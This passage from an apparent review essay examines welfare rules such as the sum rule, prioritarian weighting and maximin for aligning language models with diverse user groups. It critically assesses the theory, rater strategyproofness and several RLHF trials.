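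When developers state an assumption explicitly, they can check how much depends on it. In the running example, the sum rule selects C only if the minority's true numbers are more than 29 times the original ones, and the square-root rule only if they are more than 500 times. A developer who thinks the original numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten can therefore reject C under both rules, but cannot tell whether the sum rule selects A or B.

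## Who counts as worst off, and at what point is that judged?

Maximin and the priority rule both depend on who is badly off. The calculations so far have given each user a number from 0 to 100, which could measure how well the user's whole life goes, how well off the user is after using the chatbot, or how much the chatbot benefits the user. These measures can rank the same people in opposite orders.

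### A life, a situation or a service

A hypothetical chatbot has three users. Paula has been prosperous all her life, but the chatbot handles her native language so badly that it hardly helps her. Carl had a good life until this year, when he lost his job and then his home. Rosa has been poor since childhood and gets a lot of help from the chatbot.

| User | Wellbeing over whole life | Wellbeing after using the chatbot | Benefit from the chatbot |
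|---|---|---|---|
| Paula | 85 | 80 | **2** |
| Carl | 70 | **25** | 6 |
| Rosa | **35** | 50 | 10 |

Rosa has the worst life, Carl is in the worst situation and Paula gets the worst service, so maximin gives all the weight to a different person depending on which of these we compare. Paula has the lowest priority if we compare whole lives, with 22% of the total weight under the Nash product, and the highest if we compare benefits, with 65%.

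Prioritarians often judge who is worst off by looking at whole lives, because someone who has been poor since childhood has missed out on more than someone who has had one terrible year. On this view, a homeless man gets less priority if his earlier years were good. People who think urgent need matters whatever came before will prefer to judge him by his present condition.

The whole-life reading also simplifies the calculations, because a chatbot probably changes how a whole life goes by only a fraction of a point. If Rosa's level rises from 35 to 35.2, her welfare weight at γ = 1 falls by less than 1%, so a developer could set the weights once and maximise a weighted sum of benefits. On this reading, Rosa remains the worst off whichever policy the developer chooses, so maximin amounts to training the model for her alone.

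Like the approach in the previous section, the benefit reading measures gains over a reference policy, which here is having no chatbot. It suits a developer who thinks every customer has an equal claim to good service. Researchers mostly use something close to it, because reward scores measure the quality of replies rather than how well people's lives are going. In the travel example from Park and colleagues, the small group was on a tight budget, but if luxury travellers were the small group, a high γ would protect them instead. The person with the lowest utility is whoever has the opposite taste on every feature the assistant guessed, and could be an unusual member of the majority.

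### What a group's average hides

Chakraborty and colleagues justify maximin with the principle that society should maximise the lowest utility of any individual, but their formula takes the minimum over groups. In the running example, majority users average 80 under policy A, which could mean seven people at 90 and one at 10. Maximin over groups would give all the weight to the minority users, who are at 20, whereas maximin over individuals would give it to the majority user at 10. At γ = 1, using group averages would give this person an eighth of the weight that the priority rule requires for someone at 10. A change that took the person from 10 to 0 and raised the other seven by 2 points each would count as an improvement for the group.

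Smaller groups hide fewer differences between their members, but each one provides fewer comparisons. The guarantee by Zhong and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could increase the error. Suppose that 1,000 features describe a reply, five underlying features matter, and the guarantee must hold with 95% probability. Ignoring the unknown constants, dividing a fixed number of comparisons among 1,000 groups instead of 10 raises the bound on the error by only about 10%, because the groups share the underlying features. Fitting each group separately would make the bound about ten times as large.

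But the theorem requires each group to supply many more comparisons than there are features, so in this example 1,000 groups would need well over a million comparisons in total. Very few people would rate enough replies to form a group on their own.

Errors in estimates of individual wellbeing also cause a particular problem for maximin. Suppose 1,000 users are all at 50, but the errors in their estimated levels have a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 18, and maximin will give all the weight to someone who is no worse off than anybody else. If the developer averages the estimates in ten groups of 100, the standard deviation of the errors falls to 1 point, and the lowest group average will typically be between 48 and 49. Grouping therefore makes maximin less sensitive to errors, but it also overlooks some people who really are at 18.

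### Finding the users who are badly off

The simplest approach is to ask users which groups they belong to. Zhong and colleagues assume that the developer knows which person or group each comparison came from. The groups can be based directly on disadvantage, such as low income or disability, but the developer then has to store sensitive facts, and the people with most to fear from disclosure may decline to answer. Group membership is also weak evidence of how a particular person is doing, since some disabled people are very well off.

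A developer can instead infer groups from feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues do this by assigning each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's choices. Users don't have to declare anything, but the resulting groups share tastes, which may have nothing to do with wellbeing. A rich user and a poor user who both like short replies will be put in the same group. The developer also decides how many groups to look for, so a very small group may be merged into a larger one.

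Inference creates its own privacy risks. The developer must link each person's comparisons over time, and the pattern may reveal something the person chose not to say. Park and colleagues assume that their assistant cannot ask users which group they belong to, partly because people may not want to reveal their finances. The assistant asks about particular tastes instead, but those answers can still reveal the group. Suppose two equally large groups have opposite tastes, and each person differs from their group on one feature in ten. A single answer then identifies someone's group with 90% confidence.

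If one of the groups makes up only a tenth of users, one answer typical of that group raises the probability that a user belongs to it to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. Members of small groups therefore have to answer more questions, and disclose more, before the assistant stops treating them as if they shared the majority's tastes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats answering as equally burdensome for everyone, although the burden varies with people's circumstances.

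Individual estimates of wellbeing would identify the majority user at 10, but they require the most intrusive data, because the developer would need a continuing record of each person's health, money and relationships. A possible compromise is to weight each declared group by an estimate of how common hardship is within it. This requires less information about any one person but brings back the problem of averages.

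### A coin toss between two replies

Suppose a chatbot's answer affects two users. Reply X would leave the first user at a wellbeing level of 90 and the second at 10, reply Y would do the reverse, and reply Z would leave both at 45. The chatbot could also toss a coin between X and Y, which would give each user an expected level of 50.

Economists distinguish two ways of judging a choice under uncertainty, which Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe as looking at people's preferences before or after the uncertainty is resolved. For the rules considered here, the ex ante version applies the rule to each person's expected wellbeing. The ex post version applies the rule to each possible outcome and then averages the results.

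| Rule | X or Y for certain | Coin toss, ex ante | Coin toss, ex post | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Square roots (γ = 0.5) | 12.65 | 14.14 | 12.65 | 13.42 |
| Maximin | 10 | 50 | 10 | 45 |

Ex ante maximin favours the toss, because it gives each user an expected wellbeing of 50. Ex post maximin favours Z, because the toss leaves one user at 10 however the coin lands. The square-root rule also favours the toss ex ante and Z ex post. The toss beats Z ex ante at every value of γ, but Z beats the toss ex post once γ is above about 0.26. The sum rule gives the same answer ex ante and ex post.

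In the ex post columns, a fair toss also scores the same as giving the better reply to the first user outright. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them. Diamond was criticising the maximisation of expected social welfare, which the economist John Harsanyi had defended as part of his case for the sum rule, but the objection applies equally to ex post prioritarianism and ex post maximin. Only the ex ante rules in the table rank the toss above X.

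### Trouble for the ex ante version

Ex ante rules run into a problem after the coin toss. Suppose the coin selects X. The first user is now certain to be at 90 and the second at 10, so the ex ante rule favours another toss. The same happens after every toss, and the users never get a reply. A defender can answer that the first toss already gave both users their chance, but then the rule has to depend on the past as well as the possible outcomes.

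If Z is still available after the toss, an agent following the square-root rule will switch to it whichever way the coin landed, because Z scores 13.42 and X and Y each score 12.65. The ex ante rule thus ranks the toss above Z even though it ranks Z above both of the toss's possible results. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, develops this into a general objection. Under the principle he argues ex ante prioritarianism violates, a plan is wrong if another feasible plan would give everyone higher expected wellbeing.

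Suppose a coin is flipped before the system replies. After heads, the system can send X or Z, and after tails, Y or Z. An ex ante prioritarian using square roots would send Z in either case, so each user can expect 45 at the outset. A plan to send X after heads and Y after tails would have raised that expectation to 50. Gustafsson proves that every version of ex ante prioritarianism that judges each choice by itself fails in some case of this kind, whatever curve it uses. Sticking to the plan chosen at the start would avoid the problem, but he thinks it is arbitrary to give one past moment this authority. A developer could perhaps say that deployment is special because that is when the developer fixes the policy.

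*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a further difficulty. A person's prospects can depend on how we describe the person, and the paper argues that almost every choice of policy allows several rival sets of descriptions for the same people. We gave "the first user" an expected level of 50 from the toss. But if we describe the same two people as "whoever gets the better reply" and "whoever gets the worse reply", their prospects are 90 and 10, and ex ante maximin would now favour Z. These descriptions are rather artificial, but a developer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to calculate expected benefits for "users over 60" or for "users whose question the model misunderstands".

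### Trouble for the ex post version

An ex post rule that favours Z over the toss gives both users a lower expected level. Its defenders usually reply, as *Assessing risky social situations* notes, that expected levels leave out the inequality that will exist afterwards. This reply is reasonable in the case of X and Y, but it does not help when there is no inequality.

Suppose a risky reply would leave both users at 90 or both at 10, with equal chances, and a safe reply would leave both at 45. The users are equally well off in every outcome, and each has an expected wellbeing of 50 under the risky reply. The ex post square-root rule still favours the safe one, by 13.42 to 12.65, because the curve that gives priority to people at low levels also penalises risk. *Assessing risky social situations* calls this kind of violation "extreme and hard to justify". Gustafsson reports a result by the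 philosopher Toby Ord in which ex post prioritarianism also increases inequality. Here, the rule would even favour a safe reply that left the users at 49 and 36, which is less equal than the risky reply and worse for both users in expectation.

One repair is to use the convenient form from the first section. This means finding, for each possible outcome, the level of wellbeing that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels. The risky reply scores 50 and beats the safe one, while the toss between X and Y scores 40 and loses to Z. The two forms of the priority rule give the same ranking of outcomes that are certain, but they can rank risky options differently. A drawback is that the risky reply and the toss get different scores even though both give each user an even chance of 90 or 10. The scores differ because the users' fortunes rise and fall together only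 with the risky reply. Someone who gives priority to each person separately, without caring about inequality as such, should find that odd.

The dispute matters less when the same users ask many questions. If the chatbot tossed a coin between X and Y every time, and a user's wellbeing were the average over all the questions, both users would end up close to 50. After about 40 questions, even ex post maximin would rank tossing the coin above always sending Z. This reasoning fails for a reply about an eviction or a dangerous dose, because later good replies may not make up for it.

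### Which version AI papers adopt

Chakraborty and colleagues' method is ex ante because it averages each group's reward across prompts and possible replies before taking the minimum over groups. Suppose one policy gives a group a good reward of 60 on 90 of 100 prompts and a terrible reward of 10 on the other ten. It averages 55 and beats a policy that gives the group 54 every time. The method does not detect the failure on those ten prompts, even if they are about housing aid.

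Zhong and colleagues also apply their welfare functions to each party's expected reward. In their example of two parties and a compromise, this would rank a lottery between options A and C equal to the compromise. Maximin or the Nash product would favour the compromise if applied ex post, to the rewards after the lottery is drawn. Excluding random policies avoids having to choose between these approaches for lotteries, but each party's reward is still an average over prompts.

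Park and colleagues explicitly choose the ex post version. Their formula raises each user's realised utility to the power 1 − γ before averaging. They prove that the assistant then never needs to randomise, because a random reply's score is the average of its possible replies' scores, and at least one of those replies must score as well as the average. In their model the assistant does not know who it is talking to, so the formula does not distinguish inequality between possible users from risk to one user. A high γ would lead to the same hedged reply even if only one person ever used the assistant.

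None of these papers compares ex ante and ex post training on a language model, so it is unclear how much the choice would change a chatbot's behaviour.

### The incentive to exaggerate

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences in comparisons to steer the policy. In the paper, a training method is strategyproof if honest answers always serve a rater at least as well as dishonest ones, whatever the other raters do. The paper uses an example with two raters and two replies to show that Chakraborty and colleagues' maximin method is not strategyproof.

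Suppose the balanced reply scores ½ on both detail and warmth, and the detailed reply scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about detail, so the replies are worth ½ and ¾ to him. The second cares equally about both, so they are worth ½ and ⅜ to her, and maximin selects the balanced reply.

Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as strongly as he likes detail. The balanced reply seems to be worth 0 to him, so its minimum falls to 0. The detailed reply's minimum is still ⅜, so maximin switches to that reply. By appearing to be the worst off, the first rater raises his true benefit from ½ to ¾ and lowers the second rater's from ½ to ⅜, which leaves the second rater actually worst off.

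The sum rule is also vulnerable to misreporting. In another example, most raters benefit greatly from one reply, and a single rater very slightly prefers another. That rater claims to care enormously about a quality that only the second reply has and that nobody, including the rater, really cares about. The sum rule then selects the second reply, and nearly all the possible welfare is lost. Pooled training has the same weakness because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out, the Borda count also rewards misreporting.

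Priority rules give users another reason to misreport their wellbeing, because these rules respond to levels as well as gains. If a majority user at 80 under policy A convinced the developer that their wellbeing was really 20, they would get the same welfare weight as a minority user. The same claim would have no effect under the sum rule.

#### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any method that makes honesty each rater's best strategy can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total welfare. The proof relies on a theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. With at least three options available, a non-random voting rule that never rewards lying must either always follow one particular voter or never select more than two of the options. If one voter decides, that voter may choose something worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone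 else, when another option would have been worth almost 1 to everybody. With ten raters, the total is then 1 instead of almost 10. The result is even worse by the maximin standard, because the worst-off rater gets 0 instead of almost 1.

Picking a rater at random is also strategyproof, but it gives no priority to the worse off. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible preferences, so particular groups of raters may lose much less.

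#### Safeguards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that accepts slightly less honesty from raters in exchange for much better results. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a reply, with a margin of error. It then takes the median rater's value for each feature separately and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within the margins. Exaggeration affects medians less than averages. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one claims 500, the average rises from 3 to 102 but the median stays at 3.

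The researchers assume that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is doubtful for language models, where more detail usually means a longer reply. Under that assumption, they prove that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each rater makes more comparisons. The bound on lost welfare has one part that falls as more raters join and another that rises in proportion to their number. If the number of raters doubled, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each to hold the second part steady.

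The median is a poor safeguard for a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose eight majority users value a feature at −1 and two minority users value it at +10. The average is +1.2, so the sum rule favours more of the feature, but the median is −1. The method would therefore remove it, even if the minority valued it at +1,000. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof that the method approaches the best total welfare treats the median as close to the average when there are many raters. That is reasonable if preferences are spread symmetrically, but in this example the median would be just as far from the average with ten thousand raters split the same way, so the proof seems to need a further assumption.

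Other researchers have designed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. They also discuss a method by Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan that gradually gives more weight to the most accurate rater. If the developer judged accuracy by agreement with other raters, the method could penalise people with unusual needs.

A developer could also base priority on facts that are harder to fake, such as a documented low income. This could work if "worst off" refers to someone's life or current situation, but the developer would have to collect documents that people have good reason to keep private. It would not help if "worst off" refers to whoever benefits least from a reply, because users cannot document how little a reply was worth to them.

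## What happened when the rules were tried on language models?

Researchers have tested the sum rule, maximin and several rules in between on language models since 2022. Their trials measured people's agreement with statements, simulated users' preferences between replies, or a model's accuracy in predicting a group's answers as a stand-in for wellbeing. The trials can still show whether changing the rule alters what a model produces, who benefits from the change, and how much everyone else loses.

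### Choosing a statement by the sum, the product or the minimum

In 2022 Bakker and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into 746 small groups and asked for their opinions on political questions, such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then wrote 16 candidate statements for each group. A reward model predicted how strongly each participant would agree with each statement, and a welfare function used those predictions to pick one statement for the participants to rate.

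The system worked well with the sum rule. Groups preferred its statements to those from Chinchilla without fine-tuning in more than 70% of comparisons. Participants disagreed on about half the questions, and on 41% of those the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Picking the best of 16 candidates also beat taking a single statement from the same fine-tuned model, whether the researchers compared the average rating in each group or the lowest one.

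The choice of welfare function, however, made no difference that they could detect. In a further experiment, they selected statements using the sum, the Nash product and the minimum (maximin), then calculated all three welfare scores from people's actual ratings. Statements selected by the sum should have had the highest average rating, and those selected by maximin the highest minimum rating, but none of the expected advantages appeared. The only statistically significant difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected, with the sum rule's statements having a higher minimum rating than maximin's. This could easily be due to chance, because there were nine comparisons (three pairs of rules, each judged by three standards), and nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

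Bakker and colleagues suggest that the sum rule had already raised the lowest ratings, leaving little for the other rules to improve. This is plausible for statements meant to express a consensus. Chinchilla generated the candidate statements from the participants' opinions, so the candidates were probably all compromises. A candidate like policy A in the running example, excellent for most people and terrible for the rest, may not have been among them. The researchers also suspect that their participants were fairly alike, which would mean fewer conflicts in which the rules could give different results.

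Errors in the reward model could also have hidden a real difference. If its predictions for five people have independent errors of the same typical size, the errors partly cancel in the average but not in the minimum. The minimum is about 1.5 times as noisy as the average if all five people actually agree with a statement equally, and more than twice as noisy if one person is clearly the least satisfied. The reward model had also learned only from pairs of statements that a participant had rated at least two points apart, so it may have been bad at detecting small differences between 16 similar candidates.

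A more basic problem is the missing constant discussed earlier. Adding any number to all of one person's scores doesn't change the predictions of that person's choices. Suppose the first participant's true agreement is 6 with one statement and 3 with another, and the second participant's is 4 and 6. The first statement has the higher total, 10 against 9, and the higher minimum, 4 against 3. If the reward model puts all the second participant's scores 3 points too low, they become 1 and 3. The first statement still has the higher total, 7 against 6, but the second now has the higher minimum, 3 against 1. This kind of error can therefore make maximin choose the wrong statement but doesn't affect the sum rule's choice, which fits the odd result above.

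For these reasons, the null result is only weak evidence that the rules are equivalent in general. It does suggest that for small groups looking for common ground, using some welfare function matters more than which one is used.

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* returned to the task in 2025 with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. It compares the maximin search described earlier with picking the best of four finished statements, and with the Habermas Machine, a consensus-writing system built on a fine-tuned Chinchilla. It scores the statements by how predictable they are to a language model, and one of the search methods uses the same measure as it writes to decide which drafts to keep. A good score would therefore mainly show that the search works as designed, and would be weak evidence that a dissenting participant would agree with the statement.

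### Raising the weight of badly predicted groups

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied a worst-case rule during training. Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, described earlier, raises a group's weight when the model predicts that group's choices badly. These increases compound over training, so a group's weight reflects all its past losses, not just the latest one.

The first test used artificial data, with 300 comparisons in total from two groups whose true preferences the researchers had written. It compared the new method with ordinary training and with a simple correction for size, which gives each comparison less weight the more comparisons its group supplied. When the groups differed only in size, the correction did almost as well as the new method. When the groups were the same size but one group's preferences were harder to learn, the correction had no effect, and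 one group was still served worse than the other. The new method reduced the worst-predicted group's loss and also the largest reward error, which is the gap in reward between a group's best option and the one the trained policy ranked first.

The test on real opinions used Gemma-2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and survey answers from Nigeria (572 items), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). The researchers treated the most popular answer in a country as the preferred reply and another answer, picked at random, as the rejected one. They then compared five runs of ordinary preference training with five runs of the group-robust version.

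The group-robust version reduced the highest loss among the five countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries. During training, the weights rose for the two countries that started with the lowest accuracy and fell for the other three. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these two were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied more data than any other country and Egypt nearly twice as much as China, so a shortage of feedback does not explain the model's low accuracy on them. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that answers from these two countries were harder for the underlying model to predict from the start.

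This improves prediction, but it is little evidence about trading one group's benefit against another's. The prompt named the country, so giving one country its preferred answer rarely meant giving another a worse one. Using a single preferred answer for each country also hides disagreement within countries. If 51% of people in a country pick one option, the method counts it as the country's preference, and the other 49% have no influence on that question.

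Ramesh and colleagues report that their method has no significant advantage when groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally hard to predict. They also warn that focusing only on the worst case can lower average performance, and they offer a version with an adjustable balance between worst-case and average performance.

### Training towards the lowest-scoring group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, also from 2024, applied maximin to groups' rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues sort users into clusters by assigning each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices. They then retrain each model on its users' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, they train the policy in rounds, each time raising the reward of the cluster whose average is currently lowest, with the usual penalty on drift.

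In the small film-review experiment described earlier, pooled training had not met the minority's preference for short reviews. After maximin training, GPT-2 wrote reviews that were positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. GPT-4 simulated all the users. Each group had 40 users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. By the fourth round of sorting, the algorithm had put every user in the right cluster. This was an easy test because the researchers had set the algorithm to look for two clusters, the correct number.

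GPT-4 judged the trained models by comparing their replies to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In the last column, the second group of each pair is the minority.

| Pair of groups | Maximin | Pooled training, groups 1:1 | Pooled training, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
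| Second pair | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| Third pair | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

Maximin raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with pooled training at 10:1, and the majority does slightly better too. But the maximin model had learned from equal numbers of users in each group, while the pooled model had very little feedback from the minority. The accuracy figures given earlier show how badly a pooled reward model predicts a minority's choices under those conditions. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the rule with the effect of having more data about the minority.

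The 1:1 baseline is the fairer test because it gives both methods the same balance of users. Against it, maximin's advantage for the second group drops to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and its advantage for the first group is between 0.8 and 1.9. The average of all six gains is about 3 points. With 50 prompts and one judgement on each, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so any of these gains could be due to chance. All six favour maximin, which is somewhat encouraging, but they are not independent because the two groups in each pair were tested on the same policies. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences for training and judged the results.

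Even the fairer comparison changes two things at once, because maximin training uses a separate reward model for each cluster and pooled training uses one for everybody. Training a third policy on the plain average of the two separate rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from keeping the groups' feedback apart and how much from prioritizing the lower-scoring group. Without that policy, a utilitarian could accept all the results and attribute the improvement to better information about what each group wants.

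Both groups did at least as well under maximin as under pooled training at 1:1, so the sum rule would favour the same policy, as it does with the improved version of policy B. The rules disagree only when helping the lower group makes others worse off, which hardly happened in these results.

### When the lowest-scoring group is also small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities to test how maximin performs when the minority supplies little feedback. Maximin brought the minority near to parity with the majority only when the minority supplied about 20% of the comparisons, the same share as in the original experiment. Below that, the minority's results got steadily worse.

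Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons. Maximin optimizes the entire policy against the lowest-scoring group's reward model. If that group is also the smallest, maximin is using the least reliable scores, which can be bad for everyone.

Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to let groups share part of the reward model. Suppose d numerical features describe a reply. A separate reward model has to learn a weight for each of the d features from one group's feedback. The shared version uses everyone's feedback to learn a small number K of useful combinations of features, and then learns only how much each combination matters to each group. In symbols, the feature weights for group u are

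θ_u = B w_u,

where B contains the K shared combinations and w_u is the group's own mix of them. The approach resembles Zhong and colleagues' theoretical method, which also used all parties' comparisons to find common features.

In their analysis, the error bound for a group's separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, while the bound for the shared version shrinks with the square root of the total. If a minority supplies 50 of 1,000 comparisons, the bound for its separate model is about 4.5 times as large as the bound for the shared version, ignoring constants.

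The researchers tested this on film reviews, school arithmetic and dialogue, and left the dialogue results to an extended version of the paper. In the film review test, GPT-2 wrote for a majority that wanted brevity and a minority that mostly wanted positive sentiment. In the arithmetic test, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math solved the problems. Correctness made up 20% of each group's reward. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and "socraticity", or how far the reply proceeds by guiding questions, for the minority. The researchers generated the preferences from these formulas. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each policy earned the minority a higher reward than a maximin policy trained on the true rewards. A result near 50% would mean that errors in the reward model had done little harm.

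| Minority's share of feedback | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared model | Arithmetic, separate models | Arithmetic, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.3 | 19.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 25.2 | 26.0 | 4.9 | 25.3 |
| 10% | 28.3 | 31.8 | 11.4 | 28.9 |
| 15% | – | – | 30.5 | 24.9 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 31.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 |

The paper's headline "gain of up to 20% in win rate" is the 20-point difference on arithmetic at a 5% minority share. It depends on one very poor result for separate models, which did four times better at a 1% share even though they had much less minority feedback. The poor result looks more like an unlucky training run than an effect of group size. More typical gains are 1 to 10 points, or 17 points on arithmetic at a 10% share.

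On arithmetic, separate models performed better once the minority supplied 15% or more of the data, probably because the shared version forces each group's reward to be a mixture of the same 16 combinations. This helps a group with very little data, but it may prevent the reward for a group with more data from reflecting an unusual preference. On film reviews, sharing helped at every size tested.

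All the figures are well below 50%, so errors in the reward model still did a lot of harm under both methods. Reward also differs from benefit here, since correctness makes up only a fifth of either group's reward, though a pupil presumably needs the right answer to an arithmetic problem. The main results cover only the minority, so they don't show what the majority gave up.

#### Who the theory picks out as worst off

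Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over different replies, which roughly means the group with the weakest preferences. This would be a worrying way to identify disadvantaged people, because they may have very definite preferences.

The result is also hard to reconcile with the missing constant. Adding 3 to all of a group's rewards raises its average by 3 but doesn't change its ideal policy, so knowing the policy is not enough to work out the average. Mukherjee and colleagues recognise that comparisons don't determine this constant, and they rule it out by assuming that rewards are linear in a known set of features. Their conclusion depends on that assumption.

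Mukherjee and colleagues' estimate of how much data maximin needs includes a term that grows as one over the fourth power of the gap between the lowest group and the next, so halving the gap multiplies the term by 16. They measure the gap by how spread out the groups' ideal policies are. Zhong and colleagues' bound, by contrast, was the same for maximin as for the sum rule. The two results are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues' proof requires the algorithm to identify the lowest group correctly. Confusing two groups that are almost level should do little harm, so a developer may not need all that extra data.

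### The average and the minimum of the same rewards

Two recent trials make the comparison that *MaxMin-RLHF* lacked. They give every group its own reward and vary only how those rewards are combined. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) report the first in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. "Federated" means that each group keeps its own feedback and sends the developer only scores.

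The experiments used an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, and treated each country as a group. In one task, the model had to predict how a typical group would divide between the possible answers. In the other, it had to rank the answers from most to least popular. A small separate model predicted each country's answers from survey data, and a country's reward was higher the closer the Gemma model came to those predictions. The prompts did not name a country, unlike those of Ramesh and colleagues, so one answer had to serve all countries.

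On the first task, the choice of rule made almost no difference. One common measure gives the distance between the model's prediction and a country's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Training on the average reward and training on the minimum reward both gave an average distance of 0.05 and a largest distance of 0.06. The worst-served country was already close to the average, so maximin could improve its result very little.

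The ranking task separated the rules more. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Reward used in training | Average score over countries | Score of the lowest country |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Training on the minimum lowered the average score by 0.05 and lowered the worst country's score as well, so here maximin failed by its own standard. Even training on the maximum, which considers only the best-served country on each question, did no worse for the lowest country. (The paper's commentary gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served group, but the results table shows that 0.61 is its average.)

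Part of the explanation may be that the training and the evaluation used different versions of maximin. The training took the lowest reward on each question, whereas the evaluation averaged each country's rewards over all the questions and then took the lowest average. Suppose one way of answering gives two countries rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 on one question, and 0.4 and 0.9 on another, while a second way gives both countries 0.5 on both questions. The training would favour the second way, since its lowest reward on each question is 0.5 rather than 0.4, but the evaluation would favour the first, since each country averages 0.65 rather than 0.5. Ex post and ex ante maximin disagree in much the same way, with coin tosses in place of questions.

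#### Rules in between

The adaptive rule is one of several attempts to find a compromise. It builds on a formula that Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu and colleagues had tried in 2024 on text summarisation:

combined reward = (1/α) log [average of exp(α × each group's reward)].

When α is negative, this formula ranks outcomes in the same order as the Kolm–Pollak rules discussed earlier under measurement, with κ equal to −α. It is defined as the plain average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Of the five settings tested in the 2024 trial, only α = −1 lies between the average and the minimum, and it gives only mild priority to the worse-off group. If two groups have rewards of 0.6 and 0.8, an extra unit of reward for the lower group counts only about 1.2 times as much as one for the higher group.

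*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested a developed version of the adaptive rule. It keeps a running average of each group's past rewards and gives more weight to groups whose average is low. If one group's past and current rewards are both 0.6 and another's are both 0.8, the formula gives an extra unit of reward for the lower group about 11 times as much weight as one for the higher group, roughly what a priority rule would do at γ = 8.5. If the rewards were 0.7 and 0.8 on every question, the difference would be small enough for APPA to switch to the plain average. APPA is therefore strongly egalitarian about large gaps and utilitarian about small ones, a combination that no single value of γ produces.

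The researchers compared APPA with training on the average and training on the minimum, using three open models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. They used the same international surveys and a second set that divides Americans by characteristics such as income, religion and education. APPA improved the lowest group's score by up to 28% relative to training on the average. In most settings it also had a higher average score than training on the minimum. But when the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, predicted Americans' answers, training on the minimum gave an average of 0.823 and APPA gave 0.780.

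On the international prediction task, APPA had the highest average and the highest minimum for all three models. This apparent escape from the trade-off is suspicious, because a policy trained successfully to maximise the average has, by definition, the highest average the model can reach. If another rule achieves a higher one, either training on the average failed to reach that maximum or the model generalised differently to the test questions. The results may be useful to engineers, since a rule that spreads attention between groups could make learning easier, but they are weak evidence of how much the average user would lose if all the rules worked as intended.

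The ranking task on the American surveys shows a clearer trade-off. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the minimum produced a lowest-group score of 0.294 and an average score of 0.434, compared with 0.285 and 0.499 under APPA. Maximin therefore raised the lowest group's score by 0.009 and lowered the average by 0.065, about seven times as much. A firm believer in maximin would accept that exchange, but a moderate prioritarian probably would not. However, both policies come from small models, and a difference of 0.009 could easily disappear if the researchers trained them again.

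The lowest-scoring group in these trials may not be disadvantaged in any ordinary sense. Srewa and colleagues report separate scores for eight American groups, including Southerners, people who did not finish high school and people with incomes above $100,000. Men had the lowest score under APPA. Applying maximin to these scores would give men all the weight, because the model predicted their survey answers slightly less well than any other group's.

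## What are the strongest arguments for and against each rule?

Trials can show how much the average falls when maximin raises the lowest score, but whether the gain is worth the loss is a moral question. Most arguments about it come from philosophers and economists who were thinking about governments, doctors and parents, and some apply to language models much better than others.

### Equal concern for every unit

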